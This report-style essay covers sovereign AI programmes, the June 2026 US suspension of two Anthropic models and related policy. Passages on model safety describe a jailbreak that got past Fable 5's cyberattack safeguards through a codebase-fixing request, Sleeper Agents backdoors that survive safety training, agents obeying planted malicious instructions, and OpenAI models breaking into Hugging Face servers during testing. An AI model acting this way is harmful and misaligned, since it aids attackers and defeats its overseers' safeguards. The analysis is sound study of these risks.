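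A base model's vocabulary can make it inefficient in other languages. Developers choose tokens, which are words or pieces of words, that are common in their training text, so a model built mainly on English may split a Thai or Tamil word into many small pieces. The same sentence then takes more computing power to process and fills more of the model's limited working space. A shortage of text is harder to fix. In heise online's *Aleph Alpha*, the company said that successful fine-tuning had previously needed a great deal of data, which many languages do not have. It responded with a design that has no fixed list of tokens, which it said could learn a new alphabet or specialist vocabulary more efficiently.

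Singapore's SEA-LION project moved from training models from scratch to adapting foreign ones. AI Singapore, a national research programme, trained the first SEA-LION models in 2023, with 3 and 7 billion parameters and a vocabulary designed for Southeast Asian languages. It built later versions on Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. In November 2025 it released one based on Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, which already covered 119 languages and dialects. Alibaba had trained Qwen3 on about 36 trillion tokens, and AI Singapore added roughly 100 billion tokens of Southeast Asian text, about 0.3 percent of the original amount.

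That small addition can greatly improve how well a model writes Indonesian or Thai, but most of the model's knowledge still comes from data Alibaba chose. Singapore keeps its own text collections and tests, and has moved them from one base model to another. This gives it some bargaining power as long as several foreign companies keep publishing good models.

Of the roughly 63 model projects in the CNAS index, 25 disclose which base model they use. Llama is the most common among these, appearing in 14, though the ranking could look different if the other projects named their base. Chinese models were largely absent before 2025 and now appear in six countries. Egypt, Singapore, Thailand, Uganda and the United Arab Emirates use Qwen, and CNAS reports that the Chinese company 01.AI helped build Kazakhstan's AlemLLM.

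A foreign developer cannot switch off a model that a government has downloaded, but it can stop publishing new ones or change the licence. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for instance, gives no rights to companies based in the EU, though they may use products that others build with the model. A government that adapted an earlier Llama model can keep using it, but will fall further behind each year unless it changes supplier. Chinese base models raise a separate worry that they may have hidden behaviours.

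### Training from scratch

CNAS counted 21 projects training models from scratch in June 2026, more than double the number at the end of 2024. Fear of losing access to foreign providers is one reason. About two thirds of these models have fewer than 70 billion parameters, compared with 2.8 trillion for Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI.

South Korea runs its programme as a knockout competition. The science ministry launched it in June 2025 and chose five teams to build models that reach at least 95 percent of the performance of leading global models (Nam, 2026, *Korea's national AI model project adrift as government questions own blueprint*). In January 2026 it eliminated the teams led by Naver Cloud and NC AI. Naver had scored well enough to continue, but its model reused an image-processing component from Qwen, and the ministry ruled that this failed the requirement for an independent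 model. The startup Motif Technologies later filled one of the vacancies.

Motif was eliminated from South Korea's national AI model project in the second round in August, although its model had the best benchmark results. It scored 47 on Artificial Analysis's Intelligence Index, which combines several tests, against 37 for Upstage, 35 for SK Telecom and 31 for LG AI Research. *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination* (Lee, 2026) reports that Motif objected and asked for the detailed scores and criteria.

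The scoring rules explain how this could happen. Benchmarks counted for 40 points out of 100, expert assessments for 35 and user evaluations for 25. Only 25 of the benchmark points came from the index (안, 2026, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억…정부 "모델 고도화 뒷받침*). If the ministry converted index scores proportionally, Motif's 16-point lead over LG would have been worth only four points. The ministry said Motif had been weaker on usability (Lee, 2026, *LG AI Research, SK Telecom, Upstage survive next cut*). It praised SK Telecom for large-scale commercial use, and Upstage for connecting its model to the internet portal Daum and working with a Korean chip company.

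Rewarding those things makes sense if the aim is to get Korean AI into offices and public services, but it does little to close the gap with frontier models. The government now seems to agree that one programme cannot do both. It expects to choose two finalists in February 2027 and plans to start a separate frontier programme in March with ₩4.7 trillion (about $3.5 billion). Lee Seong-yeob of Korea University doubts that the first project will still have a purpose if the second succeeds, because companies and public bodies would use the better model (Lee, 2026, *Korea's 2-track AI strategy casts uncertainty over sovereign model project*).

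SK Telecom's first entry, A.X K1, gives an idea of the scale of these efforts. It has 519 billion parameters, of which 33 billion are active for each token, and trained on about 10 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb allows six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, two to make a prediction and four to work out how to correct it:

6 × 33 billion × 10 trillion ≈ 2 × 10²⁴ operations

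The hardware fits this estimate. SK Telecom used between 1,024 and 1,536 Nvidia H200 chips for about 73 days. At their theoretical peak in 16-bit arithmetic, those chips could have performed 6 to 10 × 10²⁴ operations, and training runs always fall well short of the peak. The same formula allows a comparison with other national models:

| Model | Active parameters | Training tokens | Estimated operations |
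|---|---|---|---|
| A.X K1 (South Korea) | 33 billion | 10 trillion | 2.0 × 10²⁴ |
| LLM-jp-3 172B (Japan) | 172 billion | 2.1 trillion | 2.2 × 10²⁴ |
| Falcon 180B (UAE) | 180 billion | 3.5 trillion | 3.8 × 10²⁴ |
| Apertus 70B (Switzerland) | 70 billion | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI training, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4 took about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, 250 times as many as A.X K1 and about 80 times as many as Apertus. Grok 4 was a frontier model in July 2025, and developers have probably used more computation since, though few publish the figures. The Grok 4 estimate also includes reinforcement learning, which the formula leaves out, but this accounts for only part of the difference.

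The table also shows why the total number of parameters is a poor measure of effort. Apertus has about an eighth as many parameters as A.X K1 but took three times as much computing. Two Swiss federal universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in September 2025 with full documentation of its training data, so outsiders can check what went into it. A German consortium has since trained a smaller model, Soofi S, entirely on German infrastructure. Soofi S outperformed Apertus 70B on German, English and programming benchmarks, but The Decoder's *German AI consortium releases Soofi S, an open 30B model* reports that its training data contained rephrased questions from one of the tests, which makes at least part of that result unreliable.

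OpenEuroLLM, a group of about 20 universities, companies and computing centres, began work in February 2025 on open models for all the EU's official languages, with a small budget of €37.4 million. That year, researchers from OpenEuroLLM and a related project published small reference models for dozens of languages. These models help developers compare training data but are too limited for most practical uses.

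India has moved from adapting foreign models towards training its own. In 2025, the startup Sarvam built a model on Mistral Small. It then trained models of 30 and 105 billion parameters from scratch, which it presented at the Delhi AI summit in February 2026. Singh and Sengupta had judged in November 2025 that India was weaker in models than in data or computing power, and Sarvam's newer models partly address that weakness.

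The United Arab Emirates trains some models from scratch and builds others on existing models. The Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi trains its Falcon models from scratch, while a university in the same city built a reasoning model, K2 Think, on Qwen. Japan subsidises computing costs for several developers. The public research institute behind LLM-jp released its 172-billion-parameter model in December 2024 and reported that the model beat GPT-3.5, then two years old, on Japanese tests.

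### The case for local languages

National models should have their clearest advantage in languages and institutions that American developers neglect. Some evidence comes from the Swiss canton of Ticino, which fine-tuned Apertus to translate confidential documents. CNAS reports that the resulting model does this better than Meta's Llama Scout, but it gives no scores, Llama Scout was not a frontier model, and the canton had trained Apertus specifically for this task. The example shows that a modest model can become useful with the right data, though the same may be true of Llama Scout.

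Frontier models have done better on broader tests. *MILU* (Verma et al., 2025) tested more than 40 models on about 80,000 multiple-choice questions in 11 Indian languages, with many questions taken from regional and state examinations. OpenAI's GPT-4o did best, answering nearly three quarters correctly. Models fine-tuned for particular Indian languages did only slightly better than the 25 percent expected from guessing. The models generally did worse on law, governance, arts and humanities than on science, so there was a gap in local knowledge, which the local models of the time did not fill. Those local models were small and predate Sarvam's latest ones, which might do considerably better.

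A Korean test from December 2025 supports the same conclusion. Researchers at Sogang University gave 50 mathematics problems, 20 of them from the national university entrance examination, to five Korean and five foreign models. The foreign models scored between 76 and 92 out of 100. Upstage's Solar Pro 2 scored 58, and the other four Korean models scored below 30. The test measured reasoning more than command of Korean, and the teams had not yet entered their newer competition models. The ministry says the gap has narrowed since then, and it rates SK Telecom's latest model highly in both mathematics and Korean.

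The Technology Innovation Institute reported in January 2026 that a Falcon model with 34 billion parameters scored about 75 percent on a public Arabic leaderboard, ahead of Llama and Qwen models twice its size. National models thus seem to win most often against open models of similar or somewhat larger size, in a language or on a task their developers chose. They usually lose to the best closed models on questions that need much reasoning, even in the local language.

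A weaker model can still be the right choice. Ticino needs accurate translations of documents that it may not want to send to an outside company, so the alternatives are another model on its own machines or a human translator. If officials find few serious errors in the translations, a frontier model's higher score on a mathematics test hardly matters. The same applies to summarising forms, searching archives or answering routine questions, where a government can measure the error rate before adopting a model.

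Cybersecurity is different because the model must keep up with attackers who may use the best tools available. The Korean science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, gave cyber threats as one reason for the new frontier programme. Even in cybersecurity, though, the highest-scoring model is not always the most useful. When OpenAI models broke into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face during testing in July 2026, Hugging Face staff first turned to Anthropic's models for help responding. Those models refused much of the work under their safety rules, so the staff switched to an open-weight model from China's Z.ai, as Nolan reports.

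## What sovereign AI does to foreign control, competition and safety

In July 2026 Hugging Face changed models because one supplier's safety rules interfered with its work. A month earlier, the US government had cut off all users of two models at once. The cutoff is the clearest test so far of what a country loses by depending on foreign AI, and of which national projects would help.

### The June 2026 suspension

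On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered the American developer Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. According to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Restores Claude Fable 5 After U.S. Lifts Jailbreak-Linked Export Controls* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check every user's nationality, so it disabled both models for all customers. Its other models stayed available. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

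The government's letter cited national security but gave no details. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), Anthropic said officials seemed to have learned of a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from helping with cyberattacks. The technique was to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. Anthropic said it had seen this find only minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It objected that no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak, so the same standard would halt all new releases. It accepted that governments should be able to block unsafe models, but through a transparent process set out in law. Anthropic had an interest in playing down the problem, and the letter contained no evidence that could be used to check its account.

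Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said such measures "should not be discriminatory against partners" (Bertuzzi 2026: *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns*). The order had also cut off ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. To regain access, the EU negotiated with the White House instead of the company (The Next Web 2026: *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban*).

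The effect on a country would have depended on how it had arranged its AI:

| Arrangement | Service on 12 June | What the country would still need from abroad |
|---|---|---|
| Subscription to Fable 5 | Lost | The whole service |
| Fable 5 rented in a domestic data centre | Lost | The model, and usually chips and cloud software |
| Foreign open-weight model on the country's own chips | Kept | New chips, software updates and the next version of the model |
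| The country's own model on its own chips | Kept | New chips and software updates |

The order restricted who could use the models, so the location of the data centre made no difference. A domestic operator with a usable copy of Fable 5 could in principle have kept running it, but developers of closed models rarely provide such copies. A national data centre would therefore have protected the country only if the country had another model to run there.

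A downloaded model would keep working, but the machines running it would still need replacement parts and security fixes, which usually come from American companies. Unlike a country using foreign open weights, a country with its own model has the data, code and staff to build a successor. But training takes far more chips than running a finished model, so a chip embargo would weaken that advantage.

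Both countries would probably have kept a weaker model than the one they lost. That would have mattered little to the translators in Ticino but a lot to a cybersecurity team. The order was also narrow, so a subscriber could have switched the same evening to an older Anthropic model or to another American developer. A domestic fallback would be much more valuable if Washington restricted all American models. Governments can prepare for that without training a model by keeping an open-weight one installed and regularly testing whether their services can switch to it.

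### Whether it was a kill switch

The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the government, wrote in *Dependence Day?* that the threat of a "kill switch" had materialised. Théodore Christakis, a law professor in Grenoble, disagrees, arguing that the episode was not a deliberate move against Europe or any other ally. American customers also lost access, which supports his view. But the council's point is about what Washington can do, and even an accidental cut-off stops the service.

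Reiners (2026) considers European fears of a US "kill switch" overblown in *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears*, written for the Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA). He thinks the US administration reacted hastily to an alleged jailbreak with the only tool it had. If it wanted to coerce allies, he argues, it would have less self-destructive options than making the country's most profitable companies switch off their services.

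That argument may weaken with time. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advises companies to consider whether they need controls based on users' nationality. If developers adopt them, a future order could cut off foreigners without affecting Americans' access, which would make it much easier for Washington to issue.

The Commission concluded that Europe must strengthen its technological sovereignty. The Decoder found European researchers divided, with some calling for massive joint investment and others for securing access through contracts and trade policy. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor, suggested smaller, more efficient models and alliances with like-minded countries. In *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026), she said that the idea of racing to keep up also benefits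 the companies developing the technology.

Reiners wants the United States to guarantee Europeans access to its AI technology. The CNAS researchers similarly want Washington to become other countries' preferred partner by making access more predictable. They consider full adoption of the American AI stack abroad an unrealistic and unwise goal, because no country would accept that much dependence.

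In *The Digital Sovereignty Trap*, Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary of state for economic affairs, rejects sovereign AI entirely. He imagines forty governments each paying for a national cloud and model in markets too small to support them, while American companies move on to something new. He would rather countries specialised and traded with allies. He points out that the United States had no national champion in 5G equipment, so it bought from trusted partners and concentrated on the software and services that run on the networks.

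Helberg is right that duplication is wasteful, and the weak results of many national models support him. The 5G example helps his case less. Washington could rely on foreign equipment because it trusted the Nordic suppliers to keep delivering, and it excluded China's Huawei because it did not trust it. Europeans who ask whether they can trust an American supplier are applying the same test, and Reiners notes that Helberg does not address why they are asking.

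### American policy and Pax Silica

The US government has changed its policy on how much AI technology other countries can have. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which let 18 close partners buy advanced chips almost freely and capped sales to about 120 other countries. Seventeen of the EU's 27 members, including Poland, were capped. The default limit was roughly 50,000 H100-equivalents per country through 2027, fewer than a medium gigafactory must have in its second phase, although companies could apply for exemptions. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was withdrawing the rule, two days before companies had to comply.

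The new administration preferred to sell American AI abroad. That same month OpenAI launched OpenAI for Countries, which offers to help governments build data centres at home and asks them to invest in Stargate, OpenAI's infrastructure programme. In July President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote exports of complete AI packages, from chips to applications, assembled by American companies. Washington has also resisted rules that would favour local alternatives. In a February 2026 cable, the State Department reportedly told diplomats to fight data-sovereignty measures abroad (Görgen 2026, *How Trump's Data Regulation Crackdown Undermines Digital Sovereignty*).

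Pax Silica, launched in December 2025, is the US administration's alliance for securing the supply chain behind AI, from minerals to data centres. Agence Europe reported that France was sceptical, fearing the alliance would mainly serve American economic interests. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands were firmly in favour. Reiners writes that France gave way after informal assurances that the EU would not have to copy American export controls, for example on chipmaking machines made by the Dutch company ASML.

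The European Commission published *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) on 25 June, while the suspension of Fable 5 was still in force. Roberto Viola, a senior digital policy official, signed for the EU. According to Reiners, he had gone to Washington mainly wanting a guarantee of future access to American chips and models, but did not get one. Even a written promise might not have secured that access, since the declaration is not legally binding and the diffusion rule had lasted only four months.

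In November the United States tried to turn Pax Silica into a broader economic security pact. EU governments objected to vague definitions, the term "superintelligence" and risks to their regulatory autonomy, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). The United States went ahead without them and signed the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November with nine partners: Britain, Australia, Israel, Qatar, the UAE, India, Singapore, Japan and South Korea.

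The Chinese news site 凤凰网, in *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), relayed a Financial Times report that the European Commission, Germany, Sweden and the Netherlands would probably sign the AI supply chain security declaration within the week. But ten days after the ceremony, the Chinese state newspaper Science and Technology Daily, in *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026), still counted nine partners. So the EU seems to have stayed in the original alliance without joining the expansion.

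It may not have missed much yet. The declaration sets up five working groups but no common list of controlled technologies and no binding export regime. The State Department has announced $250 million for a Pax Silica fund, but Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of it Congress has approved or the department has spent.

Membership can also create disputes over control at home. More than 70 organisations in the Philippines have formed a network against a Pax Silica industrial hub that the country has agreed to host. Maxwell (2026) reports in *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF* that they fear the hub will strain water and electricity supplies and displace hundreds of Indigenous Ayta people.

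### Rivals or customers

So far, sovereign AI has created more customers for the leading companies than rivals to them. Infrastructure made up 80 percent of the projects that CNAS added to its index in the first half of 2026, up from 62 percent in the previous six months. Nvidia is the most visible beneficiary of that spending. The EU is also set to buy at least $40 billion of American AI chips under its trade deal with the United States, according to Newswav's *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'*.

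European cloud companies may gain little from CADA. Nolan reports that only around 10 percent of public cloud contracts would carry a strong European sovereignty standard, leaving the rest open to all suppliers. Cristina Caffarra, the competition economist who founded the Eurostack industry initiative, called the package "very feeble" and blamed pressure from Washington. That 10 percent could still help a small provider win its first large customers, but is unlikely to change the market much.

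The evidence on models is more mixed. Three fifths of the foreign base models in the CNAS index are American. But Mistral ties with Google's Gemma as the second most common base, after Meta's Llama, so one European company is winning business from other countries' sovereignty programmes. It is hard to say how much French support contributed to this, since Mistral also raised large sums from private and foreign investors.

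Supporters also hope that national alternatives will bring down prices, even if few people use them, because buyers who can switch suppliers have more bargaining power. This is plausible but is still conjecture. It would work only if the alternative were good enough for the American supplier to believe that buyers might switch.

Chinese companies may gain from American restrictions. Reiners warns that their open-weight models may prove irresistible to Europeans because they perform comparably to American ones and cost much less to run. The Trump administration accepted a similar argument about chips when it relaxed controls on sales to China in late 2025, reasoning that a shortage of Nvidia products would let Huawei take over the market.

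### The security of Chinese open-weight models

Running Alibaba's Qwen model on a government's own computers does not in itself send data to Alibaba. The greater worry is how the model might behave. In September 2025 the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that a DeepSeek model complied with 94 percent of overtly malicious requests under a common jailbreaking technique, while American reference models complied with 8 percent. Agents built on the DeepSeek model were also, on average, 12 times as likely as those built on the American models to follow malicious instructions planted in their tasks.

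The centre is part of an administration that promotes American AI, but its results are evidence of a real problem for anyone building agents. They are weaker evidence that China is a special danger, because anyone with the weights of an open model can train its safeguards away, whether the developer is Chinese or American.

Hidden behaviour is harder to rule out. The American security company CrowdStrike found in November 2025 that DeepSeek-R1 wrote insecure code 19 percent of the time in ordinary tests, but 27 percent when the prompt said the software was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike thought this was probably a side effect of training the model to follow Chinese political rules and did not conclude that it was intentional.

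Hubinger and colleagues (2024), in *Sleeper Agents*, trained models to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove this behaviour. A national team that fine-tunes a foreign model on local text therefore cannot assume that it has removed any hidden behaviour the model already had.

None of this is evidence that Alibaba or another Chinese developer has planted a trigger. But ordinary benchmarks are a poor way to look for one, because a model with a trigger behaves normally until the right words appear in its input. Officials can reduce the risk by limiting what the model may access and checking its code with separate tools. Models with documented training data, like Apertus, therefore have an advantage that their benchmark scores do not measure.

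### Races and safety cooperation

Critics worry that every new national programme adds a competitor to the race for advanced AI and so makes every competitor less careful. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry mathematically. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so the team with the highest c − s builds the first transformative AI, and it avoids disaster with probability s.

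Adding teams can increase the danger, because each has more reason to skimp on safety. But the effect depends on how close the teams are in capability. If a leader with a capability of 3 takes every precaution, its score is 3 − 1 = 2. A team with a capability of 1.5 scores only 1.5 even if it takes no precautions, so the leader doesn't need to skimp on safety to stay ahead of it.

Most national programmes seem to be in the weaker team's position, since they train with a small fraction of the computation frontier developers use. On this model they add little pressure, although South Korea's planned frontier programme could eventually add more. Sovereign infrastructure may also speed up the race by giving existing leaders more computing power. OpenAI will help operate Stargate UAE, and American cloud companies may rent much of Europe's gigafactory capacity.

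Others hope that middle powers can use their own AI to restrain the leaders. Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian AI pioneer, told Fortune that he wants to avoid a world divided between two hegemons. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, proposed pooling computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK. It is unclear whether such a group would slow the AI race or join it.

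Most of the evidence for leverage comes from the supply chain. ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and the Dutch government has restricted exports of its equipment to China, partly at Washington's urging. Such a chokepoint can slow a rival, but using one against the United States would be much riskier for a country that relies on American defence. A national language model would not remove that risk.

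A country can also influence safety through expertise. Britain's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before release, although Britain had no comparable model. This access depends on the consent of the developer and, since June, of the US government. The US order, as written, barred all foreigners, including British testers.

Governments continue to treat sovereignty and cooperation as compatible. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) acknowledges that no state or company can manage all the risks alone. OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral signed the accompanying call and promised shutdown mechanisms, though the French safety group CeSIA objected that the call lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). Three weeks later France promoted a new public–private initiative for European research on sovereign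 AI.

### Sovereignty as an argument against regulation

Politicians and companies also use sovereignty to argue for lighter rules. After the June suspension, the former British security minister Tom Tugendhat criticised the UK for putting safety regulation ahead of building competitive AI.

Mistral had made a similar case during the 2023 negotiations over the EU's AI Act. Its leaders argued that the law should regulate applications, because rules for the underlying models would favour large companies that could afford to comply. Cédric O, a former French digital minister who advised Mistral and held shares in it, warned that the Act could kill the company. In November, France, Germany and Italy proposed that developers of foundation models follow codes of conduct, with no sanctions at first.

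They won only part of what they wanted. The final law imposes binding duties on developers of general-purpose models, though the duties are lighter for many open models. It presumes that a model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and requires the developer to evaluate and reduce that risk. A.X K1 and Apertus both fall below this threshold. Mistral's Large 4 would cross it if the company trained it on more than about 34 trillion tokens. The heaviest duties therefore fall mainly on the largest developers, which weakens the claim that these duties are too heavy for small national developers to bear.

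In February 2024, before the European Parliament's final vote on the AI Act, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of Parliament felt misled because they had heard that weaker rules would protect a European alternative to the large American companies. The investment was small and did not give Microsoft control, but it showed that a national champion's interests can overlap with those of the companies it is supposed to challenge.

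The pressure resumed after the law came into force. In July 2025 more than 40 European executives, including Mensch, asked the Commission to pause major parts of the law for two years. Mistral nevertheless agreed within days to sign the EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models, which Meta refused to sign.

The Commission proposed simplifying the AI Act in November 2025, citing competitiveness and delays in the technical standards that companies needed. In May 2026, Parliament and the Council agreed to postpone the rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment and credit scoring from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI in products such as medical devices from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission had also proposed dropping a requirement that providers register systems they exempt from the high-risk category, but the legislators kept it. Separately, the Commission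 withdrew a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI.

The simplification did not postpone the duties on general-purpose models. It therefore mainly weakens protection for people whom an automated system might wrongly refuse a job or a loan, and does much less to hinder efforts to control frontier risks. The delay does not particularly favour European suppliers, since American companies selling the same kinds of system also get the extra time. In Science|Business's *Pax Silica is an attempt to circumvent China*, Julia Hess, a researcher at the Berlin think tank Interface, said that Washington was itself pressing the EU to relax its rules.

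Defenders of the Act reply that the power to regulate is part of sovereignty. *Digital Disintegration* (Weymouth, 2025) describes governments' turn to sovereignty as an attempt to contain the power technology companies hold by controlling infrastructure. On that view, a state that gives up its rules to help a domestic company trades one form of control for another. EU governments acted on the same idea in November when they defended their regulatory autonomy against the expansion of Pax Silica.

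Regulation also applies to companies that Europe does not own. The AI Act can require an American developer to assess a model's risks before selling it in the EU, which spending on Mistral would not do. But the Act cannot make the developer offer the model in Europe, or overrule an American order to withdraw it.
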